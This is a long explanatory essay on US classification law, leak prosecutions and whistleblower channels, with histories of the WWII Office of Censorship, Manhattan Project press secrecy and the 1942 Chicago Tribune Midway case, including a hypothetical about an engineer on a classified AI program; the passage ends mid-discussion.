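# Censorship, prior restraint and leak prosecutions: how far journalism can reach secret government programs, including a classified AI effort

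## What US secrecy law forbids, and to whom

In the United States, presidential orders define which information officials may classify, contracts bind the people who see it, and criminal statutes punish some disclosures. Journalists who report on secret military and intelligence programs do not sign these contracts, and it is unsettled how far the criminal statutes apply to them. The same rules would apply if an agency or its contractor built or used advanced AI in a classified program.

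No single American statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime. A survey written for Congress, *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), describes a patchwork of statutes in which the charge depends on what the information was, who disclosed it, to whom and for what purpose. Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1989 covers many classes of government information more broadly.

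### Levels, clearances and compartments

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classification. It was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the head of ISOO, the office that oversees the system. The order defines three levels by the harm an official can reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

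The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A company's private research therefore does not become classified just because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data, is different because Congress made it secret by statute. The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment, though the official who decides usually works for the agency whose conduct is at issue.

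A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level, but the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular secret for their work. Compartments narrow access further, to named people. Intelligence agencies use them to protect sources and methods, and the Defense Department runs "special access programs" for some weapons and operations. The existence of a few of these programs is itself secret. Staff work in secure rooms where personal phones are banned, on networks with no connection to the internet.

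As a result, perhaps a few dozen people could confirm a reporter's story. Each may know only part of it, and the agency has a list of their names.

### What insiders sign

Everyone with access to classified information signs the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, also called Standard Form 312. It bound nearly 5 million people when the government revised it in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Signers promise never to divulge classified information unless they have verified that the recipient is authorized to receive it or have written permission. The promise also covers spoken and unmarked information, and signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask before disclosing it.

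The agreement applies while signers have access to classified information and "at all times thereafter", unless the government releases them in writing. Signers give the government, in advance, any royalties from an unauthorized disclosure, and they accept that it may ask a court to block such a disclosure. People who leave a program also sign a debriefing statement, agreeing to tell the FBI about any attempt by an unauthorized person to solicit classified information. On paper, this covers a reporter's call to a retired engineer about a secret project.

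People admitted to intelligence compartments sign a further agreement that requires them to submit relevant manuscripts for government review before publication. The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the Court still awarded the government his profits because he had broken his promise to submit the book for review. It added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable limits on its employees' speech even without an express agreement. Insiders are therefore subject to a standing form of prior restraint that no American court has imposed on a newspaper.

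### What section 793 forbids

The criminal provision that matters most in leak cases is section 793 of the Espionage Act, the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. It protects "national defense information", a category that courts define, and never mentions classification. (A separate provision, section 798, covers codes and communications intelligence.) Four of its subsections bear on journalism:

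- Subsection (c) punishes anyone who obtains defense documents knowing, or having reason to believe, that someone took them in breach of the act. The recipient must also intend, or have reason to believe, that the information will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.
- Subsection (d) applies to people who hold defense information lawfully and willfully pass it to someone not entitled to receive it.
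- Subsection (e) applies to people who hold it without authority and willfully pass it on, or keep it and fail to return it.
- Subsection (g) extends the same punishment to conspirators.

The maximum sentence is ten years for each offense.

Prosecutors who charge a cleared official with leaking to a newspaper must first prove that the material related to the national defense. The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), but later courts also required that the government had held the information closely and that its release be at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign country. A classification stamp is strong evidence on both points, but it does not settle the question of damage, as one appeals judge stressed in 1988 in the case of Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a defense magazine.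 If it did, the judge wrote, the Espionage Act would become the general secrets law that Congress had refused to pass. Mulligan and Elsea find that, in practice, courts tend to accept the government's word about damage without much discussion.

Prosecutors must also prove that the official acted willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. That is the only state of mind they must prove if the official handed over a document, but if the official only talked, they must also show that the official had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or benefit any foreign nation. This burden is lighter than it sounds, because at least one judge has held that a trained official's knowledge that the information was classified largely proves it.

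A leaker's good motive is not a defense to the charges. Some leak cases have collapsed or ended in reduced charges, but as of 2023 no court had acquitted anyone on the ground that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave the news site *The Intercept* one report on Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. She pleaded guilty in 2018 and received a 63-month sentence.

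The law is much less clear for reporters. Subsection (e) has no exception for the press, and read literally, it makes it a crime for a reporter to knowingly keep a leaked defense document, even without publishing it. One argument against that reading is that the subsection uses the words "communicates, delivers, transmits", while the wartime spying provision in section 794 also uses "publishes". Some judges and scholars infer that Congress deliberately left publication out of section 793.

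The First Amendment is the larger obstacle for a prosecutor. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because someone else had made the recording. But that was a civil suit involving a labor dispute, and the Court has never decided whether the government may punish a newspaper for publishing defense secrets that its source took unlawfully. As of May 2023 the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organization for receiving or publishing leaked information.

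Prosecutors have used US secrecy law against conduct close to ordinary reporting. In 2005 they indicted two lobbyists for the pro-Israel group AIPAC who had received secrets from a Pentagon official and passed them on, including to a journalist. One of the government's theories was that the lobbyists had solicited a crime by asking about matters they knew the official could not discuss, which national security reporters routinely do. The government eventually dropped the case, reportedly because of a ruling on what it would have to prove about intent and because a trial would have exposed more secrets. No higher court has decided when asking an official for secrets becomes conspiracy.

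### Five ways to limit a story

Governments have other means than charging the reporter, and they differ in timing and in who pays.

| Method | Who acts | When | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary silence | Officials ask; an editor decides | Before publication | Nobody in law; the public goes without the story |
| Prior restraint | The government asks; a judge orders | Before publication | A publisher that disobeys, through contempt of court |
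| Prosecution of the publisher | The Justice Department | Usually after publication | The reporter, editor or company, through fines or prison |
| Prosecution of the source | The Justice Department | After the disclosure | The insider, through prison and the loss of job and clearance |
| Compelled disclosure | Investigators with a subpoena, court order or warrant | Usually during a leak inquiry | A reporter who refuses, through contempt; the source, once identified |

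Voluntary silence is the hardest to study, because an editor who agrees to hold a story leaves no court file and often no published record. Prior restraint tends to draw attention to the secret, because the government has to go to court and explain why publication would be dangerous. Compelled disclosure mostly serves the prosecution of sources, and reporters resist it by claiming a privilege that American courts recognize unevenly. Together, compelled disclosure and prosecution can discourage future sources without officials having to challenge a newspaper's right to publish.

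### Lawful routes for an insider

The nondisclosure agreement states that it does not override the law on communications with Congress or on reports to an inspector general, a government agency's internal watchdog. Congress set the reporting procedure for the intelligence agencies in 1998, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* describes it. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

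An insider whose complaint stalls or is passed on inaccurately may approach the committees directly. The insider must first notify the agency's head through the inspector general, and then follow the agency's security instructions. Courts cannot review how the officials handle the complaint.

An urgent concern includes a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for an earlier report. A difference of opinion about public policy does not count. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) reports that Congress later gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide what is urgent, after a dispute over the 2019 complaint that led to President Trump's first impeachment. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, from the watchdog group POGO, calls the legal protections "toothless"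 without independent enforcement and criticizes the requirement that insiders alert their own agency before they can speak to Congress.

A different statute protects the staff of most other federal contractors. The University of Alabama's *Notice of Federal Whistleblower Protections* lists the people who may receive their reports, among them members of Congress, inspectors general, courts and the company's own managers. Reporters are not on the list, and the statute exempts contract work for intelligence agencies. (Staff at AI companies have some separate protections for unclassified work.)

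None of these schemes covers disclosures to the press, because they are meant to let people complain without revealing secrets to anyone unauthorized. As DeVine explains, an intelligence employee who gives classified information to the media gets no whistleblower protection. The disclosure can be a felony even when reporting the same facts to an inspector general can be protected.

Congress's ability to get information from contractors also narrowed in late 2026. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) describes an executive order of November 20 that requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, or risk losing their contracts. The order is aimed at companies answering Congress, and the statutes on individual complaints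 remain in place. But a committee that receives an engineer's complaint will often need the company's records to check it.

### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its first exemption lets agencies withhold records that are properly classified under an executive order. A requester can sue, and a judge may inspect the documents in private, but judges usually defer to the agency's account of the danger of releasing them.

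Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has the requested records. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the CIA's efforts to persuade news organizations not to report on the ship, and the agency would not confirm or deny that it had any. In 1976 an appeals court accepted such responses if the agency publicly justifies them as fully as it can. The executive order now permits them whenever the existence of the records is itself classified.

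Anyone may also ask an agency to review a specific document for declassification, and can make a final appeal to an interagency panel. ISOO reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, and that over half had reached it because an agency missed its deadlines.

### An invented case

Ruth is an engineer at a company that builds a Top Secret AI system for an intelligence agency. The system sorts intercepted messages by urgency. She has seen it discard genuine warnings in tests, and her manager has left those tests out of the report to the agency. She thinks the system is unsafe.

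She can lawfully tell her manager's superior or the agency official in charge of the contract, provided both have access to the compartment. The matter may end there. She can also go to the inspector general. If she says only that the system is not good enough, the office may treat it as a disagreement between engineers, so she has a stronger complaint if she reports the missing tests. A credible complaint should reach the intelligence committees within three weeks. If the inspector general rejects it, she can give notice and go to the committees herself. They may hold closed hearings or cut the program's funding, and the public may never hear of it.

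If she describes the failures to a reporter, she risks prosecution under subsection (d). If she hands over the test results, prosecutors would not need the extra proof about possible harm. The reporter's editor will probably call the agency for comment, and officials may then ask the paper to hold the story. If the paper refuses, they can seek an injunction. A leak inquiry is more likely, and it would begin with the list of people who had access to the tests. Resigning first would not help her, because her agreement outlasts the job and an article about her reasons for leaving would have to go through prepublication review.

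The reporter could instead request the test results under the Freedom of Information Act, but would first have to know that the tests exist, which Ruth cannot lawfully reveal. If the program's existence is classified, the agency will neither confirm nor deny that it has such records.

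## The Office of Censorship and the atomic bomb, 1941 to 1945

During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters nationwide to voluntarily leave out whole categories of news, and nearly all did. The office logged the calls, letters and telegrams it received from journalists. The historian Michael Sweeney used those files in *Secrets of Victory* to reconstruct how the system worked and how it handled its largest secret, the atomic bomb.

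### Two halves of one agency

Within a week of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, Army censors were opening mail between Hawaii and the mainland (McDaniel, *The war on words*, 1972). On December 18 Congress gave the president power to censor all communications that crossed the border and set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for evading the controls. President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship the next day and chose Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press, to direct it. Price answered only to the president.

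The compulsory half of the office examined international mail, cables and telephone calls. Its censors included teachers, housewives, bankers and linguists. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists some of their surviving records, including "watch lists" of people and firms that interested other agencies. McDaniel finds that some officials also used this censorship to stifle criticism of the government.

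The voluntary side of the office, which dealt with what Americans published and broadcast at home, was tiny. Peter Duffy, writing in the Columbia Journalism Review, counts sixteen people in the press division and sixteen in the broadcasting division at the end of 1942. That was about one in 450 of the 14,462 people the whole office employed at its peak in February 1943. Some forty informal helpers around the country, known as missionaries, monitored the regional papers.

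These few people administered the Code of Wartime Practices, which the office first issued on January 15, 1942, in separate versions for press and radio. The five-page press version listed subjects that editors should not cover unless an "appropriate authority", usually a government office, had released the information. These included troop and ship movements, war production, the weather and the president's travels. The broadcasters' version opened with a page that used the phrase "army behind the army", and the tone throughout was that of recruiting people for the war effort.

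The office revised the code several times. In June 1942 it added a clause on the "premature disclosure of diplomatic negotiations or conversations", then narrowed the clause to exchanges about the war when editors protested. The February 1943 edition restricted news of sabotage and included a note for editors who received unreasonable requests from anyone outside the office: "you are at liberty to appeal at once to the Office of Censorship." The note was apparently a response to demands that Army and Navy officers had been making.

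The weather clause was the one most people noticed. A baseball announcer in Chicago told listeners that the umpires had stopped play "for reasons I cannot speak of". First Lady Eleanor Roosevelt described the weather in her newspaper column in August 1942 and received what she called a "very stern letter", according to PBS's *Censorship*.

### From query to reprimand

An editor unsure whether to print a story first checked it against the code. If it touched a listed subject and no official had released it, the editor telephoned or wired the office in Washington. Someone in the press division, often a former newspaperman, read the text and raised no objection, proposed cuts or asked the paper to hold the story. Most stories never reached this stage, because editors applied the code themselves.

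The advice was supposed to concern only military security. When the columnist Drew Pearson wanted to broadcast that General George Patton had slapped a hospitalized soldier, Price disliked the story but let it through because it contained no military secret.

If a paper or station broke the code, the office called or wrote to point out the clause and ask what had happened. If a wire service had already sent out the story, the office asked the service to send its subscribers a bulletin withdrawing it. For most subjects, one outlet's breach could free the others to run the same facts, so that nobody lost a story by complying. Price made exceptions only for radar and atomic research, where one paper's breach did not free others to repeat it.

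Beyond this, Price could only publicize an offense or suggest that the Justice Department look into a violation of the Espionage Act. He could not fine a newspaper or stop its presses. "All we can do is request," he told reporters, according to a wartime news story reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*.

In April 1943 the *Los Angeles Times* threatened to break the code after the White House let six additional reporters, none of them from the *Times*, join the president's train on a secret tour. Warren Francis of the paper's Washington bureau called the office to say that the *Times* would report the trip, and asked what the penalty was and who would suffer it. Nathaniel Howard, the head of the press division, replied that if the paper sabotaged the system over one incident, "we would sock the Times with everything we had". Sweeney points out that "everything" amounted to public criticism,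 a warning about the Espionage Act and an appeal to other papers not to follow. The *Times* backed down, and Francis settled for an article about the unfair choice of reporters. Howard reworded six sentences of it so that it did not reveal the trip.

Broadcasters had more to fear, because they needed government licenses. In early 1942 the attorney general advised Price that he had the authority to take control of every commercial station in the country, but Price never used it.

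### Why editors complied

Sweeney finds thousands of violations of the code, nearly all by people who had not read or had misunderstood it. He identifies no print journalist and only one radio journalist who broke it deliberately after learning what it required.

Most Americans supported the war and accepted some secrecy. McDaniel cites a survey from the first week of the war in which 85 percent approved of the government's delay in releasing news of Pearl Harbor. Journalists mostly felt the same way, and they trusted Price, who knew hundreds of them personally. He told his staff to make suggestions, not give orders, and later wrote that "no one who does not dislike censorship" should be allowed to practice it.

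The news business was also small enough that a few telephone calls could keep a story from spreading. There were about 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and 925 commercial radio stations, and many of them took their national news from three wire services. Much of the war news came from the government, so an editor who quarreled with officials risked losing access to it.

Prosecution was a more distant threat. In 1942 a grand jury considered Espionage Act charges against the *Chicago Tribune* over a story about the battle of Midway, and every editor knew about it. Editors also knew that some officials wanted compulsory press censorship and would have used a failure of the voluntary system to argue for it. McDaniel borrows a wartime writer's description of the system as "an iron fist in a velvet glove".

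How much each of these mattered is hard to say, but Sweeney emphasizes fairness between competitors, and the *Los Angeles Times* episode supports him. The paper had obeyed the same rule about presidential travel before, but rebelled when rivals got seats on the train. An editor gives up little by holding a story that everyone else is holding too, and this may explain better than patriotism why so few broke the rules.

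### The request of June 1943

The basic science of the atomic bomb was public before the United States entered the war. William L. Laurence, a science reporter for *The New York Times*, had explained nuclear fission to readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in September 1940. In 1942 the Army took charge of building a weapon, called the effort the Manhattan Project, and put General Leslie Groves in command. Groves ran it on a strict need-to-know basis.

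A voluntary press code did not fit that rule well. When Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, proposed in early 1943 to bring atomic work under the code, Groves and the head of Army intelligence, General George Strong, had "serious reservations". Local newspapers settled the matter, because by March they were writing about construction contracts near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building plants to make uranium and plutonium for the bomb. An Army officer told Howard what the project was and asked for a complete blackout.

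Howard answered that this was impossible because much of the local coverage came from public records and thousands of workers were about to arrive. He also feared that a ban would make reporters curious. A military ban on radar news had just done so, since journalists reasoned that anything worth so much effort to hide must be a good story. Howard suggested a discreet note to editors in the two states, but Groves thought the draft revealed "entirely too much". After three months of argument, they agreed to send a nationwide note that named no places. Strong asked how many people would see it and whistled at the answer. He then proposed hiding uranium in a list of harmless elements.

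The Office of Censorship sent the note to the country's daily and weekly newspapers and all its radio stations on June 28, 1943 (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017). The office reminded editors of the code's clause on secret weapons and asked them to publish nothing about war experiments involving "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting, or any of their equivalents". The request also covered the military use of radium, heavy water and cyclotrons (a type of particle accelerator), and ended with a list of nine substances: polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium and deuterium. The list omitted plutonium, whose existence was itself a secret.

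The government had therefore sent nearly 14,000 newsrooms a rough outline of the field behind its most secret weapon. A physicist could have guessed the rest, but few editors had that training, and the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* later reported that the request had "sounded like Greek". The Associated Press was one of the few organizations to ask the reason for it. William Steven of the press division would say only that the military was working on something, and that the agency would undoubtedly know if it ever came into use.

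The decoy elements did nothing about a second risk. Science writers had been discussing uranium and cyclotrons in print, and they stopped at once after the note, which an attentive reader abroad could notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had already seen that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. Groves and Price were betting that a foreign government would learn less from a sudden silence in the popular press than from a steady supply of small stories about Oak Ridge and Pasco. Both choices were risky, but their bet seems reasonable.

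The request also left a gap, because it covered "war experiments" rather than peaceful uses of atomic energy. In October 1943 the broadcasting division cleared most of a Westinghouse radio script about the peaceful potential of atomic energy. The censors cut the word "cyclotron" and a line about uranium as a fuel, but they left in a description of a five-story atom smasher in Pittsburgh. Groves was furious, and Price told his staff to be "most cautious" from then on. The censors also persuaded the publisher of *Superman* to change a comic strip in which a cyclotron bombarded the hero.

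### Seventy-seven breaches

Groves's office kept a list of published references to the project and related subjects. Sweeney reports that 77 of them appeared after the June 1943 request, and the list does not cover the last months of the war. The figure overstates the problem, because a passing mention of uranium could count. Jack Lockhart, who had succeeded Howard at the press division, replied that journalists had had thousands of opportunities to make such references and had passed up nearly all of them.

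Some of the breaches began with officials. In December 1943 the head of the draft in Tennessee mentioned in a press release that a plant in his district was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Associated Press put the story on its wire. The censors learned of it 59 minutes later, when a Knoxville paper called to ask whether it could print the story. They got the official to withdraw his consent and the Associated Press to send out a bulletin, and most papers pulled the story, some after their presses had started.

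The most revealing newspaper story appeared in the *Cleveland Press* on March 13, 1944. John Raper, a columnist for the paper, had vacationed in New Mexico and wrote about a "Forbidden City" there. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints his story in full. Raper named Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists were designing the bomb, and estimated its population at 5,000 to 6,000. He described the fence, the mounted patrols and the armed escort for visitors. He reported that no mechanic was allowed to finish a piece of work, and that people had heard tremendous explosions. He named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge.

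Raper did not know what the laboratory was for. He reported local guesses that it was developing chemical weapons, new explosives or a beam that stopped engines in midair. Wellerstein still considers this the worst press leak of the project, because a foreign spy could have inferred a good deal from the existence of a large, guarded town run by a theoretical physicist.

The Army's inquiry suggested that Raper had not needed a secret source. Thousands of construction workers had passed through the area, the staff shopped in Santa Fe, and Oppenheimer's career was in *Who's Who*. The security chief at Los Alamos did not think his office could have prevented the story. The post's commander complained to Groves of the paper's "complete lack of responsibility" and hoped that officials could deny it "certain privileges". Groves kept other papers from picking up the story, and the Office of Censorship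 stopped *Time* magazine from running a follow-up about atom smashing on the West Coast. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

The broadcast that most alarmed the censors came in August 1944. Arthur Hale, a commentator on the Mutual radio network, told about two million listeners that the Army would split the atom and soon have a weapon, and he named Pasco. His report was far closer to the truth than anything Raper had written. It aired because the news service that prepared Hale's script hadn't checked it against the code, and nobody had explained the code to Hale. When the Army questioned him, he said he hoped the Germans had heard him and would surrender.

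John Fetzer, who then ran the broadcasting division, later called the aftermath his greatest fight with the military, which wanted to put a censor in every radio station. His office persuaded the generals to drop the idea and asked for all recordings of the program to be destroyed. Sweeney records no penalty for Hale or the network. Voluntary censorship of radio was fragile enough that one unchecked script nearly ended it.

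### A reporter on two payrolls

Laurence had understood the military importance of fission since before the war. He twice asked the censors to clear articles on the explosive power of uranium, and they refused both times. After the second refusal, his editor told Lockhart, presumably in jest, that Laurence would "commit suicide" if another paper got the story first.

In the spring of 1945 Groves needed someone to write the announcements that would follow the first use of the bomb. He asked for Lockhart, who was in charge of keeping the subject out of the papers. Lockhart said he could not be spared and recommended Laurence, a reporter at the *Times*. The newspaper gave Laurence leave, and he toured the secret plants and laboratories as the project's official historian. He was then on the payroll of both the newspaper and the government, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Top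 Secret* (2008), which describes research on his drafts.

One of Laurence's first tasks was to write false statements to explain the test explosion in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. He prepared four before the test, ranging from a loud but harmless blast to a disaster that killed many of the project's leading scientists. He was to be present, so the last was also his obituary. The Army released a version that blamed an exploding ammunition dump. The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb* points out that the statement reassured people whom the test was exposing to radioactive fallout.

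Reporters in New Mexico interviewed witnesses anyway. The Associated Press sent the censors a story about a blind woman many miles from the site who had asked her brother-in-law, "What's that brilliant light?" Two of Groves's officers wanted to suppress it, but the censors persuaded them that a ban would attract more attention than the story. It ran in New Mexico, and papers in the East ignored it.

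On August 2 the Army told the managers of the *Times* that it was about to use the bomb, so that they could prepare. After the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, Americans got their first account of the weapon from press releases that Laurence had written, as PBS's *Bombshell* recounts. In a later article he quoted Groves on Japanese reports of deaths from radiation: "If this is true, the number was very small." Radiation had killed thousands. Democracy Now!'s *The Exception to the Rulers* accuses Laurence of repeating a denial that he had reason to know was false.

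Laurence gave the public a detailed account of the science within days, which no outsider could have done. But he owed his access to the general whose work he was describing, and because no other reporter had access, readers could not check his account against another.

### Who knew and who did not

Price called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", and he was right as far as the American public goes. But History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's finding that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. Drew Pearson, who published most of what he learned, knew about the bomb many months before the test and kept quiet.

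People inside the project often talked about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the Army's declassified history, which records over 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks were careless remarks. In one investigation, agents traced a series of Southern sermons about the energy in uranium 235 to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

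Germany and Japan do not seem to have gained anything from the press leaks, and Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck. Soviet intelligence, however, had sources among the scientists, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos. A press code could not have prevented this spying. By 1945 the Soviet government knew a great deal about the bomb, which American voters were funding without their knowledge.

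Congress also knew little about the bomb project, which cost about $2 billion. The Army hid the money in other parts of the budget. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation into war contracts, began asking about the plants. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944, mainly to keep the money coming. Truman learned what the plants were making when he became president in April 1945.

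The case for secrecy was strong while Germany might have been building its own bomb, but that reason ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The silence continued for three more months, during which a small circle of officials decided, without public debate, to use the weapon on Japanese cities. A debate might not have changed their decision, and it would have removed the element of surprise. The secrecy also left people living near the plants and the test site with no chance to ask about the danger to themselves.

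The code also covered matters that had less reason to be secret. Sweeney concludes that during the 1944 election campaign, Roosevelt used the clause on presidential travel to hide his failing health and his meetings with a former lover, Lucy Rutherford. That summer he was away from the White House and off the record for 35 days. Reporters asked to mention that his train had stopped near Rutherford's estate, but the censors refused. Roosevelt won in November and died the following April. Price thought the president's secrecy was excessive, but he answered only to the president.

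In another case the press's silence may have led to deaths. Late in 1944 Japan began sending bombs across the Pacific on unmanned balloons, and in January 1945 Price asked the press not to report them, so that the Japanese could not learn where they landed. In May a balloon bomb killed a minister's pregnant wife and five children on a Sunday school picnic in Oregon. Because of the blackout, they had read no warning. The local papers reported an explosion "of unknown origin". The Army then began warning schools and civic clubs by word of mouth, which started wild rumors as far east as Minnesota. Price told the head of Army intelligence that he could not ask newspapers to ignore what officials were telling half the country, and the Army and Navy finally issued a public statement. The blackout did keep Japan from learning that the weapon was nearly useless.

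### Standby plans and the British notices

The censors lifted most restrictions on atomic news the day Hiroshima was bombed, but asked the press to keep withholding how the bomb was made. The White House and the Army then wanted Price to request silence on the subject even after his office closed, but he refused. Truman ended press censorship on August 15, 1945, the day after Japan agreed to surrender, and Congress created the category of Restricted Data the following year.

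TIME noted that the office's last big project was a report on how to do the job in the next war. In his twenty-five-page plan, Price recommended creating a copy of his organization, under a civilian director, as soon as war was declared. He warned that a successor was most likely to make a fatal mistake in the voluntary treatment of press and radio. Some of the planning continued for decades. *Civil Censorship* (1965), a U.S. Army field manual, made the secretary of the Army responsible for continuous preparation, although it dealt with civilian communications in occupied territory and did not cover the American press.

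The domestic plan came closest to use in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy telephoned Price, who was 71 and retired, and asked him to become director of censorship again if the naval quarantine of Cuba led to war with the Soviet Union. Price felt he could not refuse. The crisis passed, and no later president has set up such an office for the American press. EBSCO's *U.S. Office of Censorship* (2024) notes that the cooperation of World War II did not continue in later conflicts.

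MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* explains that Britain's wartime press censorship was voluntary, although many people believed the government could order newspapers to print or omit whatever it liked. An older voluntary arrangement, which began in 1912, outlasted the war and continues in peacetime as the system of Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices. A committee of officials and senior journalists agrees on and publishes a handful of standing notices, which cover military operations, weapons, intelligence and special forces work, sensitive sites, and people in sensitive posts.

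An editor who is unsure about a story can ask the committee's secretary for advice in confidence and is free to ignore it. This is much like calling Price's press division, but British editors face a broader secrets law than Americans do, and following the advice does not protect them from prosecution. In June 2013 *The Guardian* began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The secretary sent editors a confidential reminder of the notices, and the newspaper kept publishing the documents.

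## Charging the publisher: the Chicago Tribune in 1942 and Julian Assange

The Office of Censorship could only ask newspapers to keep quiet. When the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story in June 1942 that could have revealed to Japan that its naval code was no longer safe, the Roosevelt administration tried to indict those responsible under the Espionage Act, but a grand jury refused. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Reporters Committee and historians win bid to unseal grand jury transcripts*, this was the only time the government had tried to prosecute a major newspaper under the act for publishing leaked secrets. In 2019 prosecutors charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, under the act, although he was not bound by any promise of secrecy to the US government. He pleaded guilty five years later, before any American court had ruled on his defense.

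### A list of ships

On June 7, 1942, three days after American planes wrecked four Japanese aircraft carriers near Midway Atoll, the *Tribune* ran a front-page article under the headline "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". The article named Japanese warships and sorted them into a striking force, a support force and an occupation force, though it did not mention codes. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, recognized the list. It was almost the same as one that Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had radioed to a few senior officers on May 31. Nimitz's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor had compiled that list from intercepted Japanese messages, and a Japanese officer who read the *Tribune* might have guessed that the Navy was reading Japan's coded messages.

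The article had a Washington dateline and cited "reliable sources in Naval Intelligence", so King's staff first questioned Commander Arthur McCollum, an intelligence officer in Washington. McCollum cleared himself by comparing the article with the raw text of Nimitz's message, which contained the same misspelled ship names. The Navy Department had corrected those names in its own copies, so the writer must have seen the message somewhere else.

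He was Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* war correspondent who had been aboard the carrier *Lexington* when it sank in the Battle of the Coral Sea in May, and had helped rescue burned sailors. He then sailed home with the survivors on a transport ship, the *Barnett*. Elliot Carlson, who wrote a book about the affair, reconstructs the voyage in an article for HistoryNet. Commander Morton Seligman, the *Lexington*'s second-in-command, had arranged for his radio officers to decode fleet messages, even ones not addressed to the *Barnett*. A courier was supposed to show each message to Seligman and four other officers, collect their initials and lock it away. But Seligman was sharing his suite with Johnston, and he sometimes read messages aloud to whoever had come by for coffee. On the evening of May 31, several officers saw a penciled copy of Nimitz's list on a table in the suite before it disappeared.

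Johnston first told Navy admirals that he had identified the ships using *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a standard reference book. He returned that afternoon and admitted that he had copied names from a scrap of paper he found on his desk. He had shown his notes to the managing editor, J. Loy Maloney, on the night of June 6, after Nimitz announced the victory. A colleague, Wayne Thomis, made up the attribution to naval intelligence, and Maloney added the false dateline. The paper had accidentally pointed toward the Navy's codebreakers while trying to make its scoop sound more authoritative.

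Maloney looked at the voluntary code, which restricted news of enemy ships only in or near American waters, and decided that he did not need to call the censors. Carlson took a less charitable view in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code* (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017). He thought the editors knew they could not get an answer before their deadline.

### "A beautiful mess"

Frank Knox, the secretary of the Navy, asked for indictments on June 9, and President Roosevelt wanted them too. The *Tribune* had attacked Roosevelt for years, and Knox published a rival newspaper, the *Chicago Daily News*. Time's *Navy v. Tribune* reported that the *Tribune*'s publisher, Robert McCormick, called the case one more attempt to intimidate his paper. To keep politics out of the case, Attorney General Francis Biddle gave it to William D. Mitchell, who had held the same office under a Republican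 president.

Mitchell had doubts within days. Most of the relevant provisions required proof that the accused intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe that harm would follow. Mitchell wrote in *Newspaper Article of June 7 about Naval Engagement near Midway* (1942) that a jury would hardly believe that of the *Tribune*, because its staff still did not seem to realize what they had revealed. He preferred the one clause that did not require such proof, the forerunner of today's subsections (d) and (e) of section 793.

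But under that clause Mitchell had to show that nobody had authorized the disclosure, and the Navy had weakened its own case. War correspondents normally signed a promise to submit everything they wrote to naval censors, but nobody had asked Johnston to sign one. The Office of Censorship had also conceded to the *Tribune* that the article did not break the voluntary code.

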